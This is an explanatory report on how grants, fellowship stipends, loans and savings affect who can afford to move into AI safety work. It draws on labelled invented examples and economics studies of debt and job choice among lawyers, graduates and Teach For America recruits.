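# Paying living costs for people entering AI safety: grants, stipends and their effect on who joins the field

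## Entering AI safety and the months before a first job

AI safety is the effort to reduce the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. Part of it is technical research, such as working out what happens inside a model (interpretability), testing models for dangerous abilities, or building safeguards meant to work even if a model misbehaves. The rest is governance and policy, which includes academic research on how states and companies should manage AI, and jobs in ministries, regulators, think tanks and advocacy groups. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, uses the term for both parts.

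Most people who enter AI safety from another career first spend some months learning the subject, trying it out and applying for places, and they are unpaid for much of that time. Since about 2018, philanthropic funders have covered living costs for some of these people through individual grants or through training programmes that pay participants.

The AI safety field is small, but its exact size is uncertain. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (Stephen McAleese, 2025) estimates that it has roughly 1,100 full-time equivalents, about 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, compared with 400 in his 2022 count. For each organisation, McAleese looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output, then made what he describes as an intuitive guess. Readers thought several of the guesses were too low. One estimated that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people,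 where McAleese had 30. Another noticed that his figures for past years were all higher than in the 2022 edition, and inferred that he was still missing a good share of the technical researchers. McAleese replied that he had added organisations and changed his method.

80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* also treats 1,100 as a probable undercount, because that count leaves out people at organisations that do not call their work AI safety, and estimates "a few thousand" instead. 80,000 Hours also credits BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, with nearly 1,000 former students now in full-time AI safety roles. On McAleese's count, those alumni would make up about nine-tenths of the field, which is hard to believe. Either the field is much larger or "role" is defined broadly here.

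Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run programmes for newcomers, estimate that about 2,000 research fellows and 300 other fellows will train in 2026. Some people take more than one fellowship, so the number of people will be lower than 2,300.

### The usual order of entry

Many people first encounter AI safety at university. Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, reports a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. A quarter of them named a university group among the four strongest influences on their careers. People ten years into a job have no such group and more often start with an online course. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, 38 leaders of AI safety organisations said how applicants should prepare. BlueDot's courses topped the list, followed by several fellowships.

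After the course, entrants study independently for a while, usually with a project. Technical entrants learn machine learning and try a small piece of research. Policy entrants read legislation, write, respond to public consultations or volunteer on a campaign. The 38 leaders put a lot of weight on doing this in public, because employers want to see that applicants can do the work. Once entrants have something to show, they apply for a fellowship. MATS is the best-known in technical research, and Horizon and IAPS run fellowships for people heading into policy. After that, entrants look for a job.

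| Stage | What it usually involves | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| First course or reading group | Evenings beside a job or a degree | None, but any existing salary continues |
| Independent study or a trial project | Weeks or months, often full-time | None |
| Applying for fellowships | Forms, tests, interviews, then a wait for the start date | None |
| Fellowship | Some months of mentored work | Usually a stipend |
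| Looking for a post | More applications, often with work tests | None |
| First post | Ordinary employment | Salary |

Many people skip a stage or repeat one. In Bergal's account, Marius Hobbhahn started safety research alongside his PhD in 2022 with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, paused the PhD, did MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Ryan Kidd took an early AI safety course during a physics PhD, failed to get into two research institutes, joined the pilot round of MATS and now co-leads it. Another of her respondents did two consecutive fellowships before applying for a job. Bergal gathered these stories from people whose work she rates highly, so they show routes that succeeded but not how many other people stalled.

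The path can be shorter outside technical research. Several of the 38 leaders said one to three years of relevant experience plus a BlueDot course or a fellowship could be enough to get hired. For policy roles, the relevant experience is general policy work, which people mostly get in ordinary jobs or in internships that may be unpaid.

### Runway, stipends, grants and fellowships

Runway is the number of months a person can cover their living costs without a salary. It equals their savings divided by their monthly shortfall, which is their spending minus any income they still have. Someone with $18,000 who spends $3,000 a month and has no income has six months of runway. If a partner or freelance work brings in $1,000 a month, the same savings last nine months.

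A fellowship is a fixed-term programme that selects participants and gives them mentoring, usually with a stipend. The stipend is a regular payment for living costs that depends on taking part and is not a salary. A career transition grant pays an individual's living costs for a defined period while they move into a new field or test it. The main practical difference is that a fellowship provides a timetable, a mentor and a group of peers, while a grantee proposes the period and plans how to use it.

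Funders' terms for this support often overlap. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* describes the award as a "fellowship grant" and states that it is neither a salary nor a contract for services. The award includes regular check-ins with an adviser. BlueDot expects recipients to work on the transition full-time and to return any remaining money if they get a full-time job partway through.

### Three different needs for money

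People who ask for "time to transition" may want money to decide whether to enter the field, money to learn skills, or money to live on until they get a job. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* lists applicants the funder would consider, and most of them fit fairly clearly into one of these three groups.

Some people are still deciding whether to work on AI safety, such as a former senior machine-learning engineer at an AI company who wants six months to study the subject and look into career options, or a professor who takes a year's sabbatical to explore possible contributions. Deciding against it would be a good result for either of them, because they would find out before anybody had spent years on it. BlueDot accepts applicants who do not yet know how they will contribute, provided they have a serious hypothesis and a way to test it.

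The recent physics PhD on the same list has already chosen a direction and wants six months to work through a machine-learning curriculum and do some interpretability projects. A software engineer on the list similarly wants three months to study for information security certificates. Grants like these should produce something a stranger can inspect, such as a paper, a piece of code or a qualification.

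Time spent waiting for a job is harder to fit into these grants. Coefficient Giving's nearest example is a management consultant who spends three months exploring ways to use their skills and applying for jobs, which is partly deciding and partly waiting. BlueDot lists moving into a role among the uses of its grants, but asks for weekly updates on what the grantee has produced. Someone who has finished learning, has applied everywhere sensible and only needs rent until the interviews are over has little to report, though their living costs are just as high.

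The distinction matters because a shortage of money has different effects in each case. People who lack money while deciding whether to enter the field stay in their old jobs and never find out whether they would have been good at the work. Those who lack it while building skills can still learn, but more slowly, in the evenings. Those who lack it while waiting for a suitable job take the first one they can get, after they have already paid for training.

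Recipients' needs also change after the money arrives. Bryce Cai, who had co-founded a biology software start-up, received a Coefficient Giving grant to spend three to six months moving into technical AI safety. He planned to work through introductory projects, but dropped that plan when SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, offered him an internship. He built a test of how well AI agents can use protein-design tools, and later took a full-time job at SecureBio.

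### A software engineer with six months of savings

This invented example shows when a person's savings run out. Joanna is a software engineer who spends $3,000 a month, including $1,400 in rent, and has $18,000 in the bank. She lives alone and her parents cannot help. The timings below are assumptions, though her months of study match those in Coefficient Giving's examples.

She takes an introductory course in the evenings, losing some sleep but not spending any of her savings. By the end she thinks the problem is serious but cannot tell whether she would be useful. Her job leaves her too tired to find out, so she resigns.

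She spends the first month deciding what kind of work to do. She reads, talks to people in the field, tries to reproduce a published experiment, and concludes that technical research suits her better than policy. For the next three months she studies and builds a project she can show. By then she has spent $12,000 and has enough money left for two more months, which is about what a careful person would keep in reserve anyway.

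Suppose someone with two months of savings applies for a fellowship that starts in three months. If she gets through the third month, the fellowship pays a stipend she can live on for three months, but she saves nothing. Finding a job afterwards takes another three months, and she has no savings to cover them.

Joanna needed to cover thirteen months of living costs between resigning and receiving her first salary. Her stipend covered three months and her savings covered six, leaving her four months, or $12,000, short. She could afford the study itself, but not the periods before and after the fellowship when she was waiting for other people's decisions.

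If every fellowship instead turns her down, she reaches the seventh month with no money and a gap in her CV. She can foresee this well in advance, so the shortfall may change her plans without ever causing a missed rent payment. She may go back to ordinary software jobs in the fourth month, with her project finished but her applications unsent, or she may work out the costs beforehand and never leave her job.

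A grant could fill the gap, but it matters when Joanna applies. Coefficient Giving aims to decide within six weeks and BlueDot within about two. If she applies after she resigns, a six-week wait uses up a quarter of her runway. If she applies while still employed, she risks nothing but can only show work she has done in the evenings, and BlueDot looks for concrete recent action as well as good intentions.

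Alexandra Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft when she took a BlueDot course and decided to change careers. A grant from Coefficient Giving let her leave her job, study over a summer and take a master's degree in machine learning at University College London. She then interned at Berkeley and joined the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models.

In governance, people can need funding at a different point, when they already have a profession. Cecil Abungu, a constitutional lawyer, used a grant in 2020 to spend a year immersed in AI governance, split between two research institutes. He lacked paid time to apply his legal expertise to a new subject.

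### Who pays

A handful of organisations supply most of the money that comes up in these stories:

- Coefficient Giving, which went by the name Open Philanthropy until Coefficient Giving (2025) announced the change that November, spends mainly the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and funds both individuals and training programmes.
- The Long-Term Future Fund made grants to individuals such as Hobbhahn. It has now closed, and EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* has taken its place, with early-stage grants to individuals and organisations.
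- BlueDot Impact is a British organisation that teaches introductory courses and also makes grants to people changing careers.
- MATS, which began as a part-time project of Stanford students, runs a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors.
- The AI companies, Anthropic among them, employ safety researchers and also run paid fellowships of their own.

These sources overlap, so an applicant who counts five possible funders is partly counting the same one several times. Bergal names MATS and BlueDot among the biggest grantees of her team at Coefficient Giving. For several weeks from May 2026, BlueDot also helped Coefficient Giving assess applications for transition funding.

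The success stories don't settle whether the money changes who enters the field. A grant can bring in someone who would otherwise have stayed in another career, help someone who was already coming to arrive some months earlier or better prepared, or pay for a move that savings or family would have covered. Cai estimates that without his grant he would have entered AI safety several months later. Bergal quotes a grantmaker who had both a Coefficient Giving career grant and a governance fellowship, and who thinks they would probably have entered the field anyway, but more slowly. Both people received funding and stayed. Learning whether funding changes who enters would also require hearing from people who ran out of money and from those who, unlike Joanna, never quit their jobs.

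## How savings and the risk of failure shape a career change

A grant adds to the cash a person can live on, so the formula for runway becomes:

runway = (savings + grant) / (monthly spending − side income)

A $30,000 grant would raise Joanna's $18,000 to $48,000 and her runway from six months to sixteen.

Lower spending extends a person's runway just as extra cash does. The *Grantee Residency*, a residential programme for people working on AI safety and similar risks, charges between nothing and £900 a month for a room and food. If Joanna paid nothing there and gave up her flat, she would save her $1,400 rent, and her $18,000 would last just over eleven months. She would need a grant of almost $16,000 to last as long in her flat. However, the first stay is only six weeks, and she would have to resign without knowing whether it would be extended.

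A grant can also reduce side income. BlueDot does not let its grantees keep even a part-time job. With a $30,000 grant, someone in Joanna's position who earns $1,000 a month on the side would have twenty-four months of runway if they could keep that income, but sixteen if they had to give it up. Coefficient Giving may change the size or length of a grant when the recipient finds other income.

### How extra months change the chance of an offer

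Suppose Joanna has an 8% chance of a suitable job offer each month, whatever happened in the months before. Her chance of at least one offer in n months is 1 − 0.92ⁿ, which is about 39% over six months and about 74% over sixteen. Each month adds less than the one before, so the seventh raises her chance by almost 5 percentage points and the sixteenth by a little over 2.

This assumes that she could get an offer from the day she resigns. She actually plans to spend the first four months choosing a direction and studying, which leaves two months to search without the grant and twelve with it. The grant then raises her chance of an offer from 15% to 63%. People who have to study before they can apply therefore gain more from the same grant.

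It's hard to know whether 8% a month is realistic. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews from 2026, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 with people who run organisations or recruit for them. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single post. A randomly chosen applicant would need to apply for about 56 such posts a month to have an 8% chance. A hiring manager also described rounds in which at least 20 candidates looked ready to advance. Someone who was always among those 20, with the same chance as the others, would reach 8% with about two applications a month. So 8% may be about right for a strong candidate, but it is far too high for an average one.

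These differences between applicants are the main reason not to assume a constant monthly chance. *Job Seekers' Perceptions and Employment Prospects* (Mueller, Spinnewijn and Topa, 2020) uses a survey of American households to compare what unemployed people expected with what happened to them. Each month, 25.8% of people in their first six months out of work found a job, compared with 12.7% of those who had been out of work for longer. In the paper's model, selection accounts for about 85% of this decline, although the margin of error is wide. People with good prospects find jobs and leave the group, so those who remain have worse prospects on average, even if nobody's own chances have changed.

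When a funder pays for ten extra months of searching, those months can lead to fewer offers if career changers differ in their chances, because people with better chances tend to get offers first. Suppose half of all career changers have a 14% monthly chance of an offer and half have 2%, so the average at the start is still 8%. About 35% get an offer within six months and 59% within sixteen. The extra months add 24 percentage points, compared with 34 if everyone had a constant 8% chance. More than two-thirds of the people still searching after six months are from the half with a 2% monthly chance.

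One person's chances of finding a job can also change over time. Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo (2013), in *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions*, sent fictitious résumés to real job postings in 100 American cities. Employers were less likely to call back applicants who had been out of work longer, and most of the decline came in the first eight months. Mueller and colleagues consider the evidence from such experiments mixed, and note that fewer callbacks may not mean fewer jobs. A career changer's chances might improve, because they may have a project to show by the fifth month.

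The wait for an offer also varies. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes a professional who went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a role managing a small team. If Joanna had resigned on the day she applied for that job, she would have run out of money two months before the decision.

A grant that provides a very long runway can also pay someone to continue a job search that they would have ended if they had judged their chances correctly. Mueller and colleagues found that unemployed people do not lower their estimates of their chances of finding work as the months pass, so the long-term unemployed expect to find work much sooner than they do.

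### How much runway to hold

In 80,000 Hours' *Why even our readers should save enough to live for 6-24 months*, Benjamin Todd (2015) recommends that most of the people his organisation advises save enough to live on for at least 6 to 12 months, and says that 12 to 24 months could be good for flexibility. He had noticed people who gave away much of their income, or worked for very low wages, and had almost no savings. The savings he recommends are meant both as a reserve against illness or job loss and as a fund for taking opportunities.

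Ordinary financial advice mainly covers how much to hold in reserve. Liew (2026) advises Canadians who want to quit their jobs and suggests three to six months of expenses as a baseline. Joanna is well prepared by that standard, but in the example that ended with a job, she was still four months short.

Todd's example shows how long it takes to save enough. Stephanie, an invented software engineer, wants a year to test a business idea and some months afterwards to find work if it fails. Cutting her spending from $2,000 to $1,000 a month would double her runway from four months to eight, but she wants eighteen. If she also saves an extra tenth of her income, she needs another 20 months to get there. Todd accepts that runway matters less for people who think it especially important to make a difference now. Many people enter AI safety for that reason, so following his advice would mean waiting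 when they least want to.

*A plea to the laid off from an ex-Googler* recommends a cheaper approach for people already looking for work, which is to continue their ordinary job search and add a few AI safety applications, since each one takes little effort. This suits people whose experience already qualifies them for a post, but is less helpful for someone like Joanna, who needs months of study before she can apply.

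### When a test of fit is worth paying for

A test of a new career can be worthwhile even if most people who take it go back to their old work. Suppose someone has a 30% chance of being a good fit for AI safety. Compared with staying in their present job, a good fit is worth 100 and a bad fit costs 60. If they switch without testing, the expected value is:

0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 60 = −12

Now suppose that they can first take a test that costs 10 and reliably reveals whether they fit. They switch only if the answer is yes:

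0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 − 10 = +20

Seven in ten people return to their old work, losing 10 each but avoiding a loss of 60. Someone who cannot afford the test does best to stay in their current work, which is worth 0. This person therefore misses out on 20 on average for lack of cash, even though they would probably have decided against the career after taking the test.

With these payoffs, switching without testing first is better than staying only if the chance of a good fit is above 37.5%. Testing first is better than staying from 10% upwards. If no test were available, people between those two figures would sensibly stay in their old jobs, though some of them would have been good at the new work. Above 83%, switching without a test is the best option.

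The conclusion depends on how accurate the test is. If it is right 80% of the time, for good and bad fits alike, its net value falls from 20 to 5.6. Below about 72%, it is not worth taking. Some fairly ordinary ways of spending a grant could be less accurate than that. For example, four months of studying alone, with no experienced person reading the results, may show whether someone enjoys the subject but not whether they are good at it.

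Rejections are often uninformative too. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes many applicants who heard little or nothing about why organisations had turned them down, so they could not tell whether they lacked skill or had applied at a bad time. In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, someone who started in the area in 2016 describes a similar problem with research. The writer could tell whether software worked, but was always unsure whether research was useful. More feedback might have helped, but getting it would have meant buying time and building relationships.

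The cost of 10 also has to include more than rent. Joanna gives up a salary while she tests the career, and she may have to explain the gap to her next employer. A grant that pays only her living costs doesn't cover all of this.

### Four obstacles that money treats differently

People stay in their old jobs for different reasons, and a grant helps with some much more than others. Some people would change careers if they could pay for the months in between, and could probably repay the money later, but cannot borrow it now. Economists call this a liquidity constraint, and a grant addresses it directly.

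In *Why I'm not yet a full-time technical alignment researcher*, a programmer describes needing an income to cover rent and food. Funders and employers could provide one, but they want to see evidence of ability first, and the programmer's full-time job leaves too little energy in the evenings to produce it. A few months of funding would let the programmer produce that evidence. The programmer also mentions poor sleep, worry that published ideas could speed up dangerous AI, and uncertainty about whether their skills are good enough, so money alone might not have been enough.

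Even people with plenty of savings may decide against a career change because they fear that it will fail and they will have to return to a worse job than the one they left. A résumé experiment by Kroft and colleagues suggests that this fear is reasonable. A grant protects their savings but does not get them their old job back.

Some people, however, overestimate this risk. In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2021) ran an experiment with people who were struggling with a decision and agreed to flip a coin. On important questions, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship, people whose flip came up for change were more likely to make one, and were happier six months later than those whose flip came up for no change. In the paper's 2016 version, Levitt suggested that people may be too cautious about life-changing choices. His subjects were already undecided and willing to let a coin influence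 them, so the finding applies best to someone like Joanna, for whom the decision is close, and is not a reason to push people who have good grounds for staying.

A grant cannot make up for permanently lower pay, because the grant ends. If the new career pays $40,000 a year less, the difference over ten years is $400,000, and a $30,000 grant covers nine months of it. The problem goes away only if salaries in the field rise or the person needs less money. Not everyone faces it. *A plea to the laid off from an ex-Googler* describes the posts it discusses as well-compensated, and a software engineer who commented on a 2026 account of changing careers said they would happily take a big pay cut to work full-time on AI and animals.

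Finally, some people doubt that AI is as dangerous as others claim, or that they could help. In *junk heap homotopy's Shortform*, the writer says that believing they weren't smart enough was the biggest thing that had put them off AI safety research. They spent fifteen years on other things, including a virtual-reality company that failed, so they were evidently willing to take financial risks. Money helps people who doubt their ability when it pays for a good test of it, though the test will sometimes confirm the doubt. Doubt about the danger takes less money to settle, since anyone can read the arguments in the evenings. Paying people who remain unconvinced may only encourage them to sound more certain than they are, which makes screening them harder.

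### Who can afford to try

The same savings last much longer in some households than in others. Everyone in the table has $18,000 in savings, and the last column adds a $30,000 grant for each person.

| Situation | Monthly shortfall | Runway from savings | Runway with the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives with parents | $1,500 | 12 months | 32 months |
| Lives alone, like Joanna | $3,000 | 6 months | 16 months |
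| Lives alone and repays debts | $3,500 | 5 months | 14 months |
| Lives alone and buys health insurance | $3,600 | 5 months | 13 months |
| Supports a family | $6,000 | 3 months | 8 months |

The grant covers 20 extra months of living costs for the person who lives with parents and 5 for the person who supports a family. A fixed sum therefore lasts longest for people whose costs are already low.

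Debt and health insurance also affect when it is sensible to resign. Liew advises people with credit-card balances, personal loans or large car payments to consider paying these down first, because high-interest debt is harder to manage without a salary. Doing so uses money that could have covered living costs after resigning. He also suggests checking the price of replacement health cover, or using the employer's benefits before they end. For someone with a chronic illness or a sick child, the worst case is a large bill in an uninsured month, which an average monthly budget does not show.

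Visa rules can prevent a career change even when a person has enough money. A migrant whose right to stay depends on their employer may have to leave the country soon after resigning, however long their savings would last. Access to grants can also depend on location. BlueDot cannot send money to 23 countries and territories, including China and India, while Coefficient Giving accepts applicants from any country. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that travel, visas and other commitments made multi-day, in-person work tests difficult for candidates.

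Relatively few people have both the savings and the freedom to use them. Fortune's *Two in five workers say they have enough money to live without* (2022) reports a survey of more than 2,000 American adults by BambooHR, a human-resources software company. Two in five said they could afford more than six months without work. Among people who had quit, 56% were living on savings and 48% on help from family. Respondents may have misjudged their finances, and the survey was not about unpaid study, but it shows how often family money replaces pay.

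If only people with six months of savings could try AI safety, and savings were unrelated to ability, the field would miss about three-fifths of the Americans who might have been good at it. This would disproportionately exclude people with children and people whose parents cannot help them financially. It would also exclude many mid-career professionals with mortgages, some of whom have the management and government experience that organisations say they want.

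The interviews in *New talent is coming to AI safety* are consistent with this. Three of the professionals could afford the transition themselves but knew others who could not. Seven had reached a point where continuing no longer seemed sustainable. But at least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families, so having dependants does not rule out the move. Most of the interviewees came through the authors' earlier article on the subject, so they were unlikely to include people who had given up long before or had never started.

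*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) is a fuller account by someone still changing careers. Marais, a freelance web designer, spent about six months treating her paid work like a side project while she redesigned websites for two AI safety organisations without pay. By June 2026 she had promising leads but no contract. Karen Maria Alston, who had taken a similar path, replied that the system may be selecting people who can afford long uncertainty over people who could contribute most. One of Alston's mentors was leaving the field because her family needed an income.

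### Loans, part-time study and protected leave

A loan gives Joanna the same sixteen months as a grant, but she has to repay it whether or not the move succeeds. Repaying $30,000 over five years at 8% interest costs about $610 a month, which she could manage on a software engineer's salary. The repayments become harder if she finds that she is a good fit and takes a lower-paid research job, so the loan pushes her towards the better-paid career even when she has learned that research suits her. Researchers have studied how debt affects job choice in other professions.

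Loans make the most sense for people whose only obstacle is a lack of money and who expect to earn well after changing careers. Even they may struggle to get a loan, since banks prefer borrowers with an income. Todd says people can't easily use loans to cover periods without income.

He also considers pooling savings as insurance. If four people each have a one-in-four chance of losing their jobs, and each would then need $20,000, they could each put $5,000 into a common pot instead of saving $20,000 apiece. With only four members this is risky, because there is about a 26% chance that two or more will need the pot in the same year. A larger group would reduce that risk, but somebody would still have to decide who deserved a payout and who was freeloading. A career grant resembles a pool funded by outsiders, and the funder has to make the same judgement.

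Part-time study removes most of the financial risk. Joanna's four months of full-time work would take about sixteen months at ten hours a week, and she would keep her salary. This works well for people with predictable hours and energy to spare, but poorly for parents of small children. Grants can also support part-time study. Robi Rahman, a former chemical engineer, used a Coefficient Giving grant for four months of part-time study and internships while he finished a master's degree in data science. He then worked at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI development, and now works on technical governance at MIRI, an AI safety research institute. He was fitting the study around a degree, which is easier than fitting it around a full-time job.

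Leave with a guaranteed return addresses the fear of having no job to go back to, which a grant mostly does not. The best evidence comes from people who started businesses. Gottlieb, Townsend and Xu (2016), in *Does Career Risk Deter Potential Entrepreneurs?*, studied a Canadian reform that extended job-protected maternity leave by about five and a half months, to a full year. Mothers who gave birth on or after 31 December 2000 got the longer leave, and those who gave birth a day earlier did not. They compared the two groups in the 2006 census, and used fathers as a further comparison to account for other changes around the same date.

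The longer leave raised the share of mothers who were self-employed five years later by 1.9 percentage points. The additional businesses included firms with paid employees, so the mothers were not just filling time. The effect was concentrated among women from industries where people who leave to start a business and later return take a large pay cut. It was also stronger in industries where new businesses need little capital, which makes a trial period cheaper, or often fail, which makes it more informative.

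This supports the idea that people avoid uncertain work because they fear for their careers, and that some act differently when they have a safe way back. It's weaker evidence about moves into AI safety, because longer leave did not increase moves to another industry among the mothers who stayed in ordinary employment. Time away seems to have helped women who already had an idea to pursue, without making people in general change careers. Many people who are only vaguely worried about AI have no such idea, unlike Joanna.

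Sweden gives workers up to six months of protected leave to start a business. An employer who offered the same leave to a worker testing a new career would remove much of the worker's risk, though the worker would still need money for the six months. Few employers have a reason to offer this leave, because they would bear part of the cost and might lose the worker at the end. A funder cannot offer it, because it does not control the worker's old job.

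### Who should pay for the attempt

The case for a subsidy is that most of the benefit from good AI safety work goes to people who never pay for it. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the person who switches receives only 20 of the 100 from a good fit and the rest of the world receives 80. If that person has to pay for the test, its expected value to them is 0.3 × 20 − 10 = −4, so they do not take it, even though it is worth 20 to everyone combined. If a funder pays the 10, the person gains 6 on average and the rest of the world gains 14 after the cost of the grant.

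The figure of 80 could be much smaller, or negative if the grantee ends up making AI more dangerous. Another commenter on Marais's article had seen people worry that MATS gives talented people the skills to work for xAI, an AI developer. The funder's return also depends on how many people would have taken the test at their own expense, because that determines the cost per additional entrant.

One objection to paying living costs is that people who spend their own savings show they are serious. Funders cannot see motivation directly, and risking $18,000 is better evidence of it than writing a good application. People who persist without support may also cope better in a field where funding remains uncertain. After describing how hard entry was, Marais wondered whether it was somewhat appropriate to select people who can withstand uncertainty, given how few donors the field relies on.

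The signal reflects wealth as well as commitment. Spending $18,000 is a serious sacrifice for Joanna because it is everything she has, but someone with $500,000 in investments can spend the same amount out of curiosity. Someone with no savings cannot send the signal, however committed they are. Unpaid work is a similarly flawed signal because it is harder for people with children or two jobs. Marais had also heard that organisations sometimes take advantage of newcomers who feel they should sacrifice themselves for the cause.

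A funder can ask for a sacrifice that depends less on wealth. Joanna gives up her salary when she accepts a grant that covers only her living costs, and someone who only wanted money would do better to keep the job. This test works less well for people who are unemployed or poorly paid, because they give up little. A funder can learn more from the work they have already done than from their savings, as long as it considers how much free time they had for that work.

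## What paying living costs has done in other professions

People who receive money for a career change differ from people who do not. They may be keener or more able, or may have heard about the grant from a well-connected friend, so those who later do well in the new field might have done so without the money. Economists who study lawyers, teachers, company founders and scientists have found ways to separate the effect of the money from the effect of these differences. AI safety funders have published no comparable studies.

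### Lotteries and near misses

In a lottery, researchers choose at random who gets the money from a group of people who all qualify. With enough people, those who get it and those who don't will be about equal in keenness and family wealth, so a later difference in their careers is probably due to the money. But results from small lotteries can be misleading. If everyone in two groups of 50 has a 60% chance of taking a job, the share who take it will differ between the groups by ten percentage points or more about a third of the time through luck alone.

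Most funders do not want to choose by lottery, but many score their applicants, so researchers can compare the careers of people who narrowly won funding with those of people who narrowly missed it. Suppose a funder ranks 200 people and pays the top 50. The people in 50th and 51st place are probably much alike, but only one gets the money. The result of this near-miss comparison applies to borderline applicants and may be wrong for the person in first place, who might have had other offers. If most of the rejected applicants found money elsewhere, the comparison measures the effect of getting money from one funder instead of another.

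### Student debt and public-interest jobs

Field (2009), in *Educational Debt Burden and Career Choice*, studied a lottery at New York University's law school that assigned students one of two kinds of financial aid. Some students took out a loan, which the school would repay if they worked in public interest law. For others, the school paid the tuition, and they had to reimburse it if they did not work in public interest law. The two packages had the same monetary value, but only the students with loans were in debt before they started work.

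Students whose tuition the school had paid went into public-interest work at a rate 36 to 45% higher than those who had borrowed. This is a relative increase, so a rise from 20% to about 28% would fit. When the school announced the lottery results before students enrolled, those offered tuition were also twice as likely to enroll. Part of the effect was therefore on who entered the law school. Because the packages had attracted different people, comparing the careers of those who enrolled no longer isolated the effect of the packages on career choice. The students had also been admitted to a leading law school and could take well-paid corporate work.

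Rothstein and Rouse (2007), in *Constrained After College*, examined a larger change in student debt. An unnamed, highly selective American university replaced the loans in its financial aid with grants, first for new students from low-income families under a policy announced in 1998, then for everyone on aid in 2001. Among students with financial need, average borrowing fell from $15,485 in the classes of 1999–2001 to less than $3,500 in the classes of 2005 and 2006.

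Graduates in 2006 faced a different job market from graduates in 1999, so Rothstein and Rouse used students who did not need aid as a comparison. A recession would affect both groups, so comparing them would remove its effect. They also calculated how much each student should have borrowed under the university's rules, because actual borrowing depends partly on family habits that could also influence careers.

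The study covered 8,641 students with complete records. Each extra $10,000 of debt reduced the chance of a first job in a non-profit, government or education by 5 to 6 percentage points, or roughly a third, since about 17% of students took such jobs. It also raised starting salaries by about $2,000 a year, although that estimate is less certain. Repaying $10,000 over ten years at 6.8% interest costs $1,380 a year, and $2,000 of extra pay leaves $1,340 after tax at 33%, so on average the extra pay nearly covered the repayments.

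Unlike Field's lottery, this reform made students richer, because it replaced loans with grants that they did not have to repay. But student debt is only a little over 1% of a typical graduate's lifetime earnings, which should barely affect the career choice of someone who can borrow freely against future income. The study's main limit is that its job data come from a survey in the week before graduation. The survey covers only first jobs, so it does not show whether indebted graduates moved into public-interest work after repaying their loans.

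The two papers explain their results differently, and a funder choosing between loans and grants needs to know which explanation is right. Field's result suggests that people dislike owing money even when the debt costs them nothing extra, which would make loans a poor substitute for grants. Rothstein and Rouse think it more likely that graduates are short of cash early in their careers and cannot borrow more, in which case a loan at that stage would help.

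Rothstein and Rouse's evidence comes from donations to the university, which asks final-year students to pledge gifts for the years after graduation. Students who simply dislike debt should already know this and pledge less, while those who will be short of cash may not foresee it. Debt seemed to reduce actual gifts by more than it reduced pledges, which fits an unexpected shortage of cash. The estimates are imprecise, and they call the finding suggestive.

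A later study, Luo and Mongey's *Assets and Job Choice*, used a representative sample of American college graduates and compared year groups within the same college as the college's financial aid changed. It found that graduates with more debt took jobs with higher wages and reported lower job satisfaction. Other studies disagree about wages. Hampole's *The Effect of Student Debt on Entrepreneurship* lists five that link debt to higher wages, five that link it to lower wages and one that finds no effect. Hampole notes that researchers often attribute these differences to small surveys and one-off policy changes.

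There is therefore good evidence that debt pushes graduates of elite institutions away from low-paid work they would otherwise choose, and weaker evidence for everyone else. The evidence also gives little guidance on the $30,000 loan that Joanna considered. Three times the effect of $10,000 would be a drop of 15 to 18 percentage points, which would eliminate nearly all of the 17% who took public-interest jobs. The effect probably levels off before debt reaches $30,000, but the study cannot show where.

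### A few hundred dollars for new teachers

The closest parallel to a career transition grant comes from Teach For America, a non-profit that places graduates as teachers in low-income areas of the US for two years. Its recruits typically leave college in May, attend about six weeks of training and start teaching around September. Many must pay for a move and a summer without wages, so the organisation offers grants and interest-free loans. In *Liquidity Affects Job Choice*, Coffman, Conlon and colleagues (2019) increased the offers to a randomly chosen group of the 7,295 people who applied for help over three years. The applicants did not know that their offers were larger than usual.

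Most applicants would have made the same decision without the extra money. The exception was the tenth of applicants in the worst financial position, of whom 61% joined on the standard offer. An extra $600 in grants raised that share by 11.4 percentage points, an extra $600 in loans by 12.2 points, and an extra $1,200 in grants by 17.1 points.

The extra $600 made such a difference to this group, whose usual offer averaged almost $5,000, because Teach For America's formula can give some applicants less than they need. Teach For America estimates what the move will cost, subtracts what the applicant can contribute, and offers the difference, up to the full cost of the move. Someone with large debts and little cash can have a negative contribution. If that person's contribution is −$1,000 and the move costs $5,000, they need $6,000 but are offered $5,000. Almost exactly a tenth of applicants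 had negative contributions, and they were the ones who responded to the extra money.

A result that appears in only one of ten groups can be a fluke. Coffman and colleagues noticed the pattern after two years, then repeated the experiment with a third year's applicants and found much the same effects. That year they also offered some of the better-off applicants an extra $1,800, and these applicants still did not respond to the money. The researchers also shuffled the records of who had received which offer, repeating this 100,000 times, and searched each shuffle for an equally strong effect in any of 55 groupings. Such an effect appeared in 293 of the shuffles, or about 0.3%. Coffman (2019), the registry entry for *Liquidity Affects Job Choice*, was filed only after the trial had ended, which makes the repeat year more important.

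Loans worked about as well as grants. A grant is worth more because nobody has to repay it, so applicants who were weighing up their total pay should have responded more strongly to grants. The need for cash by June explains the result better, and a later survey supports this explanation. Among people on the standard offer who said they needed more money, 88% had tried to borrow, both in the neediest tenth and in the rest. But 24% of those in the neediest tenth were refused at least once, compared with 14% of the others.

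This is hard to reconcile with Field's finding that debt itself puts people off, but the debts were different. A Teach For America recruit borrowed a few thousand dollars without interest and repaid it within about two years from a salary that was already agreed, while a law student faced a much larger debt and had not yet chosen a job. People may mind debt much less when they know how they will repay it.

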